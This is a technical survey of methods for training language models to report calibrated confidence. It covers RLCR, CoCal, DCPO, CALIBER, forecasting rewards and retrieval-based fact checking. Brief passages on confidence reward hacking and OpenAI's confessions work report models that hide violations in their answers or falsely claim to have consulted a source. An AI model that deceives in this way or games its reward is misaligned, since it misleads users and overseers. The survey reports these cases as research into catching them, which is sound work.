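A confidence head takes as input the model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token. The simplest head, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability. A small network with several layers can also detect combinations of numbers. Training minimizes the Brier or logarithmic penalty on the head's output and changes only the head's weights.

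A second full model can instead read the text of the question and the finished answer, then output the probability that the answer is right. Damani and colleagues built one from Qwen2.5-7B, the base model they had also trained to write the answers. Training uses the same loss as for a head and changes only the second model. The drawback is that every question then needs two large models.

PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Leng and colleagues used, already includes a network that can supply the confidence. This network, called the critic or value network, reads the response so far and predicts its final reward. PPO reinforces responses that do better than predicted. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the predicted reward estimates the probability that the answer is right, and the critic's loss is the Brier score. That loss trains the critic, while the policy learns from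 the reward for correctness. Wu and colleagues used the critic's prediction at the last token as the confidence. GRPO has no critic because it compares each response's reward with the group's average instead of a prediction.

When the model writes the confidence number itself, it bases the number on everything it has written so far, and training with a reward such as RLCR's updates the policy.

Damani and colleagues compared three of these options with the number that a model trained on correctness alone gives when asked.

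| Source of the confidence | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Mathematics ECE | Mathematics AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-trained model's own number | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Linear probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Second full model | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Number written after RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.67 |

The written number was best on HotpotQA, but in mathematics the second model was clearly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. RLCR caught up in mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.78, when the researchers first trained the model on 500 examples of written error analysis. Smaller second models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, did better when they could read the RLCR model's analysis of its own possible errors, while a second model with 7 billion parameters did about as well without it.

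Wu and colleagues compared the critic with a written number on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using a smoothed ECE that does not depend on how answers are grouped. The critic had a lower error on BeyondAIME (0.06 against 0.18) but a higher one on AIME 2024 (0.07 against 0.03). The written number had a slightly higher AUROC on both, for example 0.90 against 0.88 on BeyondAIME. Both methods had much lower error than asking a model trained with ordinary PPO for a number, which gave a smoothed ECE of 0.56.

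The critic gives a prediction at every token, but Wu and colleagues found that these predictions don't show where a solution goes wrong. The prediction fell when the model detected a contradiction, not at the earlier mistake that caused it. The critic estimates whether the final answer will be right, and a step can be wrong long before the text makes failure look likely.

### A head trained on labels that already exist

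RLVR produces many answers already marked right or wrong. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) used these answers to train a confidence head, a method they call CoCal. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Each of the 120 training steps drew eight responses to each of 256 questions, for a total of 245,760 labeled responses.

The head's input for each response combines the final layer's saved hidden state at the last token with the average of that layer's states over the whole response, 8,192 numbers in total. The head passes them through four layers, of 2,048, 1,024, 512 and 256 units, and outputs one probability. Its loss is the squared difference between that probability and a target. The policy trains exactly as it would without a head, so the head cannot reduce the policy's accuracy. The head also cannot cause confidence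 reward hacking, because its output never affects the reward for an answer.

The researchers trained the head afterward, by replaying the saved states in their original order, though they call this learning confidence alongside ability. The training took about 15 seconds.

They tried two kinds of target. Suppose six of the eight responses to a question are right. The binary target is the usual label, 1 for each right response and 0 for each wrong one. The group target replaces the 1 with the share of responses that were right, here 0.75, and keeps the 0 for wrong responses. It is meant to separate questions the model solves reliably from those it solves occasionally.

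The group target biases the head toward low confidence. If the head cannot distinguish right from wrong responses to a question, its best output is the average target, which is p (the share of responses that are right) with binary targets and p × p with group targets. In this example, the group average is 0.56 instead of 0.75. The results on five mathematics tests are consistent with this bias. Average accuracy was 63.8%, while average confidence was 0.644 with binary targets and 0.593 with group targets. The binary version also had a slightly better ECE and AUROC.

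The table shows averages over the five tests: MATH500, two years of AIME, and two years of AMC, an easier US school competition.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR model asked for a number | 60.2% | 0.339 | 0.723 |
| Agreement among ten answers from the RLVR model | 63.8% | 0.129 | 0.904 |
| Same head, trained on new responses after RLVR | 63.8% | 0.120 | 0.872 |
| CoCal, binary targets | 63.8% | 0.096 | 0.896 |
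| RLCR | 53.9% | 0.105 | 0.857 |

CoCal's lead over RLCR in ECE is too small to matter, and RLCR had the lower ECE on both AIME tests. CoCal's advantage is in discrimination and especially accuracy. Using agreement among ten answers as the confidence score separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as CoCal did, but generating ten answers took nearly nine times as long as generating one, while CoCal's head adds only 0.2 milliseconds per response.

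The comparison with a head trained after RLVR shows how much the saved responses themselves help. That head had the same design and the same number of raw responses, but all of them came from the finished model, and collecting them took another 14 hours on one B200 graphics processor. When Ni and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight different amounts of data, CoCal had better ECE and AUROC in seven. They suggest that responses from early in training help because more of them are wrong, so the head is trained on more kinds of mistakes.

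A version of the head that reads only the question, before the model writes anything, had an AUROC of 0.785. It is less accurate because it gives every response to a question the same confidence, but its score is available within 25 to 44 milliseconds, early enough to send the drug question to a pharmacist instead of having the model answer it.

### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

CoCal keeps the two kinds of learning apart as a precaution. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, ICML 2026) offers a mathematical reason to do so, arguing that in an overconfident model, the change that most improves accuracy makes calibration worse.

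They first measured how RLVR changes confidence. As they trained Qwen3-8B on correctness alone, its average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a version of ECE that counts only overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. This appears to be confidence computed from token probabilities, because the figures match their results for that measure and not those for written numbers. The model's written confidence could not have risen as much, since it already averaged 0.983 before RLVR in Ni and colleagues' tests of the same model. It averaged 0.974 after.

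Ma and colleagues attribute the rise to the reward itself, arguing that the reward is highest when the model always gives one correct response. But their appendix shows that any mixture of correct responses earns just as much, so the reward allows a model to become this certain but does not require it.

Their argument about conflict concerns gradients. The gradient of an objective is the direction in which a small change to the weights improves it fastest. Two objectives conflict if their gradients point in broadly opposite directions, so that their product, suitably defined, is negative. For a single question, the paper derives

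product = −(slope of the calibration loss) × Cov(correctness, confidence)

The slope is how fast the loss grows as average confidence rises, and it is positive if the model is overconfident. The covariance is positive if the model's more confident responses are more often right. If both conditions hold, the product is negative.

Suppose a model gives response A half the time, with 90% confidence, and A is right. It gives response B the other half, with 70% confidence, and B is wrong. Its average confidence is 80% and its accuracy is 50%. The model could lower its average confidence by giving A less often, but that would also lower its accuracy.

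However, the derivation treats accuracy as a fixed target for the confidence, even though changing how often the model gives each response also changes its accuracy. If the model gives A 60% of the time, its average confidence rises to 0.82 and its accuracy rises to 0.6. The gap between them shrinks from 0.30 to 0.22, so accuracy and calibration improve together.

This holds in general when the calibration loss is the squared gap between average confidence and accuracy. With the missing term restored, the product is

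2 × (average confidence − accuracy) × [Var(correctness) − Cov(correctness, confidence)]

Because confidence lies between 0 and 1, the covariance cannot exceed the variance, so the product is never negative for an overconfident model. In the example, the product is 0.12, while the original formula gives −0.03.

The original argument still applies to training that holds the accuracy target fixed while it updates the policy. RLCR does not do this, because it compares each answer's confidence with the correctness of that same answer. Both formulas also assume that training can adjust the probability of each response freely. In a real network, a change that affects one response also affects others, which can create conflicts that neither formula captures. Experiments are needed to measure how much accuracy could be lost.

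### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Ma and colleagues' remedy, DCPO, keeps the written number but splits the reward. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. Training reinforces or discourages the tokens before the marker based only on whether the answer is correct. For the tokens after the marker, the reward is the negative of the gap between the stated confidence and a target. DCPO compares each reward with its own group average and applies it directly only to its part of the text, but both rewards change the same weights.

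The target is halfway between the response's own label and the share of responses in the group that are right. If six of eight responses are right, the target is 0.875 for a right response and 0.375 for a wrong one. Averaging over the group makes the target less noisy, and including the response's own label lets the model learn to tell right responses from wrong ones.

Ma and colleagues prove that separate training leads to honest confidence if the score is a proper scoring rule, but they use the unsquared gap, which pushes confidence toward the extremes. In the example, a model that cannot tell its right responses from its wrong ones does best by stating 0.875 every time, although only 75% are right. If two of the eight were right, it would do best by stating 0.125.

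DCPO nevertheless did well on five mathematics tests, where Qwen3-8B trained with it averaged 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128, compared with 60.4% accuracy for plain RLVR. Removing the separation between the rewards lowered accuracy to 57.3% and raised ECE to 0.258. This result is better evidence for keeping the rewards apart than the gradient argument is, though it comes from one model and one set of training problems.

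Damani and colleagues had less success with a related method. They started with a model that had finished RLVR and used the Brier score to reward only its written analysis and confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% on HotpotQA and ECE was 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, well below RLCR's. They suggest that a model that has just finished RLVR may be a poor starting point, or that learning to answer and learning to judge answers may each improve the other. DCPO trains the model to do both from the start.

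Ma and colleagues also tested a separate confidence network, which was given only the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each position, not the model's hidden states. It performed poorly, with an average AUROC of 0.575. They concluded that RLVR distorts a model's internal representations too much for a network trained afterward to estimate confidence well. However, the head that Ni and colleagues trained on hidden states after RLVR had an AUROC of 0.872 on the same five tests, so the hidden states still contained the information needed to do this.

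### How much accuracy RLCR costs

Damani and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy from RLCR. Ma and colleagues report that its accuracy was 4.3 percentage points below DCPO's, and Ni and colleagues report that it was 9.9 points below CoCal's. Lee and Lee (2026) tested three models in *RL-ARC*, and the table compares RLCR with plain RLVR on mathematics for each.

| Tested by | Model | Training problems | RLVR | RLCR | Difference |
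|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Big-Math | 72.9% | 72.7% | −0.2 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | Big-Math | 56.9% | 54.8% | −2.0 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | Big-Math | 66.6% | 66.0% | −0.6 |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Big-Math | 59.5% | 52.1% | −7.4 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | DeepScaleR | 60.4% | 56.5% | −3.9 |
| Ni and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | DeepScaleR | 63.8% | 53.9% | −9.9 |

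Wu and colleagues used the same reward with PPO instead of GRPO and saw no loss in accuracy. Their Qwen3-4B model scored 39.5% on BeyondAIME, compared with 36.1% after ordinary PPO, and also scored higher on both AIME tests.

The choice of model alone cannot explain the disagreement, because Qwen3-8B lost 0.6 points in one study, 3.9 in another and 9.9 in a third. Damani and colleagues also trained it on HotpotQA, where it lost 0.9 points.

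Asking for a confidence causes part of the gap, whatever the reward. When the prompt also asked for a number, the plain RLVR model's accuracy fell from 63.8% to 60.2% in Ni and colleagues' tests and from 60.4% to 57.4% in Ma and colleagues' tests. RLCR is 6.3 and 0.9 points behind these lower figures, respectively. This comparison somewhat favors RLCR, because it was trained with such a prompt and the plain model was not. Damani and colleagues avoided the problem by asking the plain model for its confidence only after it had finished its answer.

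How far RLCR falls behind plain RLVR also depends on the test. On MATH500, it was only 0.2 points behind in Ma and colleagues' study and 0.4 in Ni and colleagues'. The large losses were on small competition tests, including losses of 9.7 and 15 points on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Both studies give each test equal weight, so those 30 problems count as much as the 500 in MATH500. If every problem counted equally, the 9.9-point gap would be about 3 points. Damani and colleagues used MATH500, GSM8K and held-out Big-Math problems, which are mostly easier, so they might have missed a loss on hard problems.

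RLCR's reward gives little credit for raising a very small chance of success, which could explain a loss on hard problems but not the largest single loss, on AMC 2023. On this 40-problem test, RLCR scored 63.5% in Ni and colleagues' study and plain RLVR scored 85.8%, a gap that accounts for nearly half of the 9.9 points. The test is not especially hard for the model, and Ma and colleagues found a difference of only 1.1 points on it. RLCR also scored below the untrained model, which got 69.8% when asked for a confidence. Something probably went wrong in that run that is not typical of the method.

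One possible cause is that GRPO usually divides the difference between each reward and the group's average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight answers to a question are wrong, seven with a stated confidence of 0.1 and one with 0.2. Their RLCR rewards are −0.01 and −0.04, and the division turns this small difference into a score of −2.6 for the eighth response. When only correctness counts, a single right answer among eight gets a positive score of the same size. Since RLCR applies the score to the whole response, the update would discourage the eighth response's reasoning, even though it was no worse than the rest.

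Damani et al. left out the division and drew 32 responses per question instead of eight. Ma et al. and Ni et al. both give the formula with the division, although Ni et al. say they followed RLCR's original settings. No one has tested whether this detail explains the difference.

Results for other methods and models also vary between research groups. DCPO matched plain RLVR in its developers' tests but scored 5.0 points lower in Ni and colleagues' tests. With the larger Qwen3-14B, Ni and colleagues found that RLCR lost 0.6 points on MATH500 and 2.0 on each AIME test. Ma and colleagues found losses of 2.4, 3.3 and 5.0 points for the same model and tests. Each group compared its own method with a rival's and may have put more effort into making its own work.

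The results suggest that RLCR usually lowers accuracy by zero to a few points, and occasionally by more. More than one research group has found these larger losses, which include a 7.4-point drop for the distilled Llama model. RLCR can also lower accuracy outside mathematics. Ma and colleagues found that it scored 5.3 and 3.0 points below plain RLVR on two versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming test. A developer who uses RLCR should therefore also train a version on correctness alone and compare the two on hard problems.

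### Choosing between a head and a written number

A head avoids this risk, but using one requires access to the model's internal states, which a customer who receives only text does not have.

A head also leaves the model's words unchanged, as Ni and colleagues acknowledge. The patient may read that the antibiotic is definitely safe while the head gives that answer a 40% chance of being right. The patient benefits only if the software displays the head's number, withholds the answer or sends the question to a pharmacist. If the software displays the number, the patient still has to decide whether to believe it or the confident sentence beside it.

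A written number needs no extra software and stays with the answer when someone copies it into an email. The model can also use it in what it writes next. But written numbers can be crude. In Ni and colleagues' tests on AMC 2024, more than 99% of RLCR's responses had confidence scores in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, while the scores from CoCal's head were spread much more widely. A model can also fail to write a valid number.

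A company could show the head's number to users, or use it to hold back doubtful answers, while also training the model to write more cautiously. The written number would then need its own tests, because tests of the head's calibration don't measure the calibration of the text.

### Confessions

OpenAI has used separate rewards for a broader kind of self-report. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), its researchers trained a version of GPT-5 to write a "confession" on request after its main answer. The confession is meant to give a full account of whether the answer followed the model's instructions and policies. It is rewarded only for honesty, and its reward does not affect the main answer's reward, so the model is not penalized for reporting a violation.

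Like DCPO, this design has one model write both an answer and a report, with a separate reward for each. In DCPO, the report is a probability, which training compares with labels from an answer key. Here, the report is a confession, a written account of what the model did, and it is graded for honesty. The OpenAI researchers found that the model's confessions often disclosed failings that its main answer had hidden, and that training made the confessions modestly more honest.

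Confessions and confidence estimates catch different problems. Suppose the model tells the patient that it looked up the antibiotic in a drug reference when it did not. A confession can reveal this, while a confidence of 60% would not. But if the model has learned a wrong fact about the drug, it has nothing to confess. A confidence trained on checked answers can still be low in that case, if the model's answers to similar questions have often been wrong.

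## Labels from answer keys and resolved events

Developers train both confidence heads and written confidence numbers on labels that mark each answer right or wrong. With an answer key, software labels the model's answer by comparing it with a reference answer. Damani and colleagues required an exact match on HotpotQA, a rule that would mark "warfarin sodium" wrong if the reference were "warfarin". Less strict checkers accept equivalent answers, such as 0.5 for 1/2. With a test suite, software runs the model's program and usually labels it 1 only if it passes every test. For a prediction about a real event, the label is 1 if the event happened by a stated date and 0 if it did not.

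A confidence trained on these labels can describe a single response or the model's ability to answer the question.

### One response or the whole question

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose it answers the question about the antibiotic and the blood thinner eight times, and five of the answers are right. Each response gets its own label, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, but all eight share the question's success rate of 5/8, or 0.625.

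*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "response calibration" for agreement between confidence and the individual labels, and "capability calibration" for agreement with the success rate. As the eight responses show, confidence can match one target perfectly and the other poorly.

| Confidence on the eight responses | Squared error against each response's label | Squared error against the success rate |
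|---|---|---|
| 0.625 on all eight | 0.234 | 0 |
| 1 on the five right, 0 on the three wrong | 0 | 0.234 |

If the model gives one confidence for the whole question, the two errors differ by p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This difference is the variance of the labels, and it doesn't depend on the confidence the model gives. A model that states its confidence before it writes anything therefore has the same best confidence under both targets, here 0.625, although the individual labels are a noisier training signal.

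The targets differ once the model has a response to examine. If the model notices a contradiction in one of the three wrong responses, it should state a confidence below 0.625 for that response. Yang and colleagues describe the ideal response confidence as exactly 1 or 0, but a model can reach that ideal only if it always recognizes its own mistakes.

Estimating the success rate takes many samples. With eight responses, the standard error in this example is about 0.17. Yang and colleagues drew 100 responses per question for their tests, which keeps the standard error at 0.05 or less.

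The success rate p can help decide how many attempts to make at a question. The chance that at least one of k attempts is right is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is 98% for four attempts at p = 0.625. Yang and colleagues tested predictions of this chance for Qwen3-8B on MATH500. At 64 attempts, a linear probe using only the question had a mean squared error of 0.013. Using the label of one sampled response in place of p gave an error of 0.154, because a single wrong response sets p to 0 and so predicts that all 64 attempts will fail.

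Without training, some models estimate their own success rate very poorly. When asked for its chance of solving AIME problems, Qwen3-8B gave estimates with a squared error of 0.41, worse than random numbers (0.28) and far worse than the probe (0.06). gpt-oss-20b did much better on the same task, with an error of 0.06.

### CALIBER: one number before reasoning and one after

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, train a model to state both probabilities. The model writes a first confidence, then its reasoning and answer, then a second confidence. The target for the first number is the success rate of the group of responses, and the target for the second is the correctness of that one response:

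reward = correctness + format + [1 − (first − success rate)²] + [1 − (second − correctness)²]

Format is 1 if the response has all the required parts; otherwise the response earns nothing. Suppose one of the eight responses states 0.6 before its reasoning and 0.9 after. It earns 0.999 for the first number whether its answer is right or wrong. For the second, it earns 0.99 if the answer is right and 0.19 if it is wrong.

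The first number was hard to train because GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group. All eight responses share one target for the first number, so if they also state nearly the same number, that part of the reward has little effect. When Finlay and colleagues trained everything together from the start, the first number collapsed to a few values and never recovered. They therefore trained it alone for the first 400 of 500 steps with a 7-billion-parameter model, and for the first 100 of 500 with a 30-billion-parameter one.

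The experiment compared CALIBER with simplified versions of earlier methods, all trained on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. The table shows results on 1,000 held-out problems, with CALIBER scored on its second number.

| Confidence stated | Target | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 7B | ECE, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After (RLCR) | Own correctness | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
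| After | Success rate | 0.079 | 0.793 | 0.039 | 0.787 |
| After (simplified DCPO) | Halfway between the two | 0.059 | 0.780 | 0.027 | 0.811 |
| Before | Success rate | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| Before and after (CALIBER) | Success rate, then own correctness | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

CALIBER clearly did better with the smaller model. With the larger one, the differences in ECE are small, and the researchers picked each method's best checkpoint on the same 1,000 problems used for the comparison. CALIBER's accuracy with the two models was 0.9 and 1.6 percentage points lower than that of training on correctness alone. The larger model that stated its confidence only before reasoning had a low ECE but an AUROC near chance, so it probably gave almost the same number every time.

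Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two targets. For the larger model, this raised ECE from 0.022 to 0.087. For the smaller one, ECE fell from 0.028 to 0.024, but AUROC also fell, from 0.806 to 0.790. The algebra above suggests that only the change to the second number should do harm, because training it on the success rate teaches the model to give a number that doesn't depend on what it has just written. Training the first number on individual labels adds noise but leaves its optimal value unchanged. Matching the targets helped more consistently on questions from other subjects, where it gave a lower ECE in all six comparisons.

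### When the world supplies the label

Forecasting questions get their labels from later events, so they don't need a rater or an answer key written in advance. For example, a model can give a probability that Ukraine's parliament will confirm a certain person as prime minister by 17 July 2025, and the vote then determines the label.

A model can attempt a mathematics problem eight times and get a separate label for each attempt, but an event happens only once. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) illustrates the choice of training target with the question of whether a die will land on six. The target could be the outcome, 0 or 1, or the true probability, 1/6. Researchers can compare the two targets in a simulation, where they can compute the true probability, but for a real election they have only the outcome.

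A single outcome can reward a bad forecast. Suppose the model samples two forecasts for the die, 1/6 and 0.9, and the die lands on six. The sensible forecast has a Brier penalty of 0.69 and the reckless one 0.01, so training reinforces the reckless one. Over many rolls, the sensible forecast has the lower average penalty, 0.14 compared with 0.68. Training on events therefore needs many questions to average out luck. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds that similar events are often too rare for this averaging to work well, and that a model can earn reward on such questions without reasoning soundly.

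### Slow labels and leaked answers

Waiting months for each label would make training impractical, so researchers use events that happened after the model's training data ends, which the model should not know about. The supply of questions about these events is limited, and it shrinks whenever a developer moves to a newer model with more recent data.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions about events whose outcomes could be found in later news. The model saw only news from before a cutoff date, and a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked up the outcomes. The reward was the logarithmic score. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, training lowered the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 and its ECE from 0.218 to 0.104. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, so the model was barely better than that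 before training. The much larger Qwen3-235B had a Brier score of 0.211 without this training.

These results are meaningful only if the model has not seen the answers. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of leak. In feature leakage, the material given to the model contains information from after the forecast date, for example because a newspaper updated an old article. In parametric leakage, the model learned the outcome during its original training. In either case, the model can be rewarded for high confidence that it could not justify on a real forecast.

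### Training on a prediction market

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They used 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and later added about 100,000 software-generated questions. The model read news headlines from before a randomly chosen date and wrote a probability. The reward was the negative of the Brier penalty.

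In training, a response with no usable probability received −1, the worst possible reward. An honest forecast loses at most 0.25 on average, so omitting one was always worse on average. In testing, the researchers assigned a missing forecast a loss of 0.25, the same as for a forecast of 50%. They trained the model on each question only once because repeated passes led it to memorize outcomes.

With standard GRPO and no safeguards, forecasts drifted toward 0% and 100%, and more than 39% of them fell in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale. One gave a 0% chance that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. Turtel and colleagues attribute the drift to the step in which GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. When they removed that step, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%, but some responses contained gibberish or switched between English and Chinese.

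An example shows how the division causes this. Suppose an event has a 60% chance, and the model samples forecasts of 0.7 and 0.8. The penalty for 0.8 is 0.05 smaller than the penalty for 0.7 if the event happens, and 0.15 larger if it doesn't. On average it is 0.03 larger, so training should favor 0.7. With only two forecasts, however, the division turns any difference into a score of 1 for the better forecast and −1 for the worse. The forecast of 0.8 then scores 1 six times in ten and −1 four times in ten, so training favors it. The same holds for any pair of forecasts, so training pushes forecasts toward 100% for every event that is more likely than not and toward 0% for every other event. The unsquared penalty also pushes forecasts toward these extremes.

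The table shows results on 1,265 later questions. ReMax is a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each reward with a learned prediction and does not divide by the standard deviation.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Trained with GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
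| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained model beat o1, a leading model of the time, but the market was much more accurate than either. The model's forecasts still contained some information that the price lacked. When the market price was between 40% and 60%, simulated bets based on the model won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied.

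### Making questions from the news

People write prediction market questions by hand, which limits their number, and most have only two possible answers. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* that a model with bad reasoning still gets half of such questions right, so the reward is noisy. They instead generated questions with short free-form answers, such as the name of a new prime minister, which a model can rarely guess by luck.

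One language model wrote about 745,000 candidate questions from 248,000 news articles, and another discarded most of them, leaving 52,183. Over 40% of the questions selected partway through this filtering contained the answer in their text. The second model rewrote these, and software removed any that still revealed the answer. Training Qwen3-8B on 30,000 unfiltered questions made its forecasts worse. Training it on 10,000 fully filtered questions gave better results than training it on 30,000 with only the leaked answers removed.

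Qwen's parameters may already encode the outcomes of some events in the training set, a problem called parametric leakage. The training set covers events from January 2024 to April 2025, and Qwen's developers have not published the model's knowledge cutoff. Leakage is less likely in the test set because its events happened after the model's release.

A model trained with RLCR's reward answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of validation questions, again because RLCR gives little incentive to attempt hard questions. Adding another point for a correct answer reduced this to about 4% and improved accuracy without worsening calibration. The new reward is two points for a correct answer, minus the Brier penalty. If the model honestly reports its chance p of being right, this reward averages p + p², compared with p² under RLCR. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore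 earns an average of 0.11 instead of 0.01. Relative to the reward for correctness, the Brier penalty has half the weight it has in RLCR, which keeps it within Tan and colleagues' safe limit.

The final model, OpenForecaster8B, also trained on 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and read up to five news excerpts per question. On 302 questions from May to August 2025, it had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, which has about 15 times as many parameters. It was also more accurate than Qwen3-235B but less accurate than some other large models. Training on the same data raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 25 percentage points.

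### Learning to search for evidence

In those studies, the researchers chose what the model would read. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let the model search for its own evidence during training. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which uses 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time, on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions. The model could make up to three web searches, open pages and look up data series. Its reward was 1 minus the Brier penalty if it gave a forecast and 0.55 if it declined. An honest forecast earns at least 0.75 on average, so declining gave a lower expected reward.

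Live search makes leaks of the outcome more likely. The software blocked prediction market sites, removed pages and lines with dates after the cutoff, and had another model, Claude Haiku, judge whether each remaining result revealed the outcome. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to open a Wikipedia page on talks between the United States and Iran, and the filter rejected the page because it mentioned a date one week after the cutoff.

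On 265 later questions, training lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.185 to 0.128. The model also submitted forecasts on nearly 100% of questions, up from 79%, and its average number of searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25.

The paper emphasizes that the trained model finished ahead of four commercial models, with a Brier score of 0.254 compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. The training improved calibration, but always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, better than all five models. The researchers made the questions hard by excluding those with a market price below 10% or above 90%, but the market still scored 0.189. When models were given the market price, they scored between 0.186 and 0.215, so access to the price mattered far more than the training did.

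### AI forecasters and people in late 2026

The best AI forecasters are much stronger than these small trained models. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that on 20 August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. The forecasting start-up Preseen had come third in the spring contest. By November, Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) counted the Cup among the contests in which AI forecasters equal or beat the best people.

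In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports on a separate contest in which a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

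These contests rank complete systems, so they cannot isolate the effect of training on resolved events. Alexander notes that the leaders are usually specialized systems from forecasting start-ups that add their own software around a language model. He estimates that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind.

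## Labels from retrieval checks on long answers

An answer key can check a name or a number, but chatbots often reply in several paragraphs that mix true and false statements. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had ChatGPT write short biographies and compared them with Wikipedia. The sentences contained 4.4 separate facts on average, and 40% of them mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with unsupported ones. A single label for a whole biography would either penalize the true statements or reward the false ones. Retrieval checkers therefore search for evidence and label each claim separately.

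### Checking one sentence

Suppose a model writes that Eric Hacker is an American baseball pitcher who won the International League Pitcher of the Year award and has given money to children's charities. A retrieval checker would handle this sentence in four steps:

1. A language model splits the sentence into three claims, about Hacker's profession, the award and the charities. It puts his name in each, because a search for "he won the award" would find nothing useful.
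2. Software searches Wikipedia or the web for each claim.
3. A language model compares each claim with the search results.
4. Each claim gets a label. The first is supported. The evidence contradicts the second, because Hacker was the league's Pitcher of the Week, not of the Year (a real error that Min and colleagues found in a biography by the search engine Perplexity). If the search finds nothing about charities, the third claim is undecided.

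FActScore, one of three pipelines that established this approach, checks biographies against Wikipedia and reports the share of facts that Wikipedia supports. Human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automated version, which estimated the human-checked scores with an error of less than 2%.

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (2024), extended the method to other subjects. It used GPT-3.5 as its language model and Google as its source of evidence, according to *HalluLens* (2025). Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that SAFE tries to check everything, including "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number". Their pipeline, VeriScore, extracts only claims that evidence could plausibly settle, and uses neighboring sentences to work out what each claim refers to. Human raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's 93% of the time. *Only Say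 What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore with GPT-5.

### How to score an undecided claim

Training on the third claim about Hacker requires a numerical label. VeriScore labels the claim "unsupported", as it does contradicted claims. Song and colleagues made this choice after three people had checked 320 claims against search results. The evidence supported 176 claims (55%), contradicted 9 (2.8%) and left 135 (42%) undecided. About 94% of the claims labeled "unsupported" had therefore not been shown to be false.

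How the developer treats undecided claims has a large effect on the confidence that a model learns. The average label in this sample is 0.55 if undecided claims count as false, 0.76 if they count as half true, and 0.95 if the developer leaves them out. A model that could not tell these claims apart would get its best Brier score by stating that average for every claim.

Some claims were undecided because they were too vague. One claim mentioned a 2019 systematic review on nicotine without identifying it. In other cases, the search results confirmed part of a claim but did not cover the rest.

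FActScore also treats some missing evidence as a sign of error. Min and colleagues examined 30 facts from Perplexity's biographies that human checkers had marked as not supported. A sentence in Wikipedia directly contradicted 13 of them. Another seven were wrong based on the page as a whole, often because it left out something it should have included if true, such as an actress's role in a famous film. Three were mistakes by the checkers, typically because the fact was missing from the person's own page.

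The source of evidence also affects the labels. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google search with a Wikipedia search. The number of supported claims in each answer correlated at 0.93 with SAFE's count, compared with 0.82 for unsupported claims.

### LoVeC: a number after every sentence

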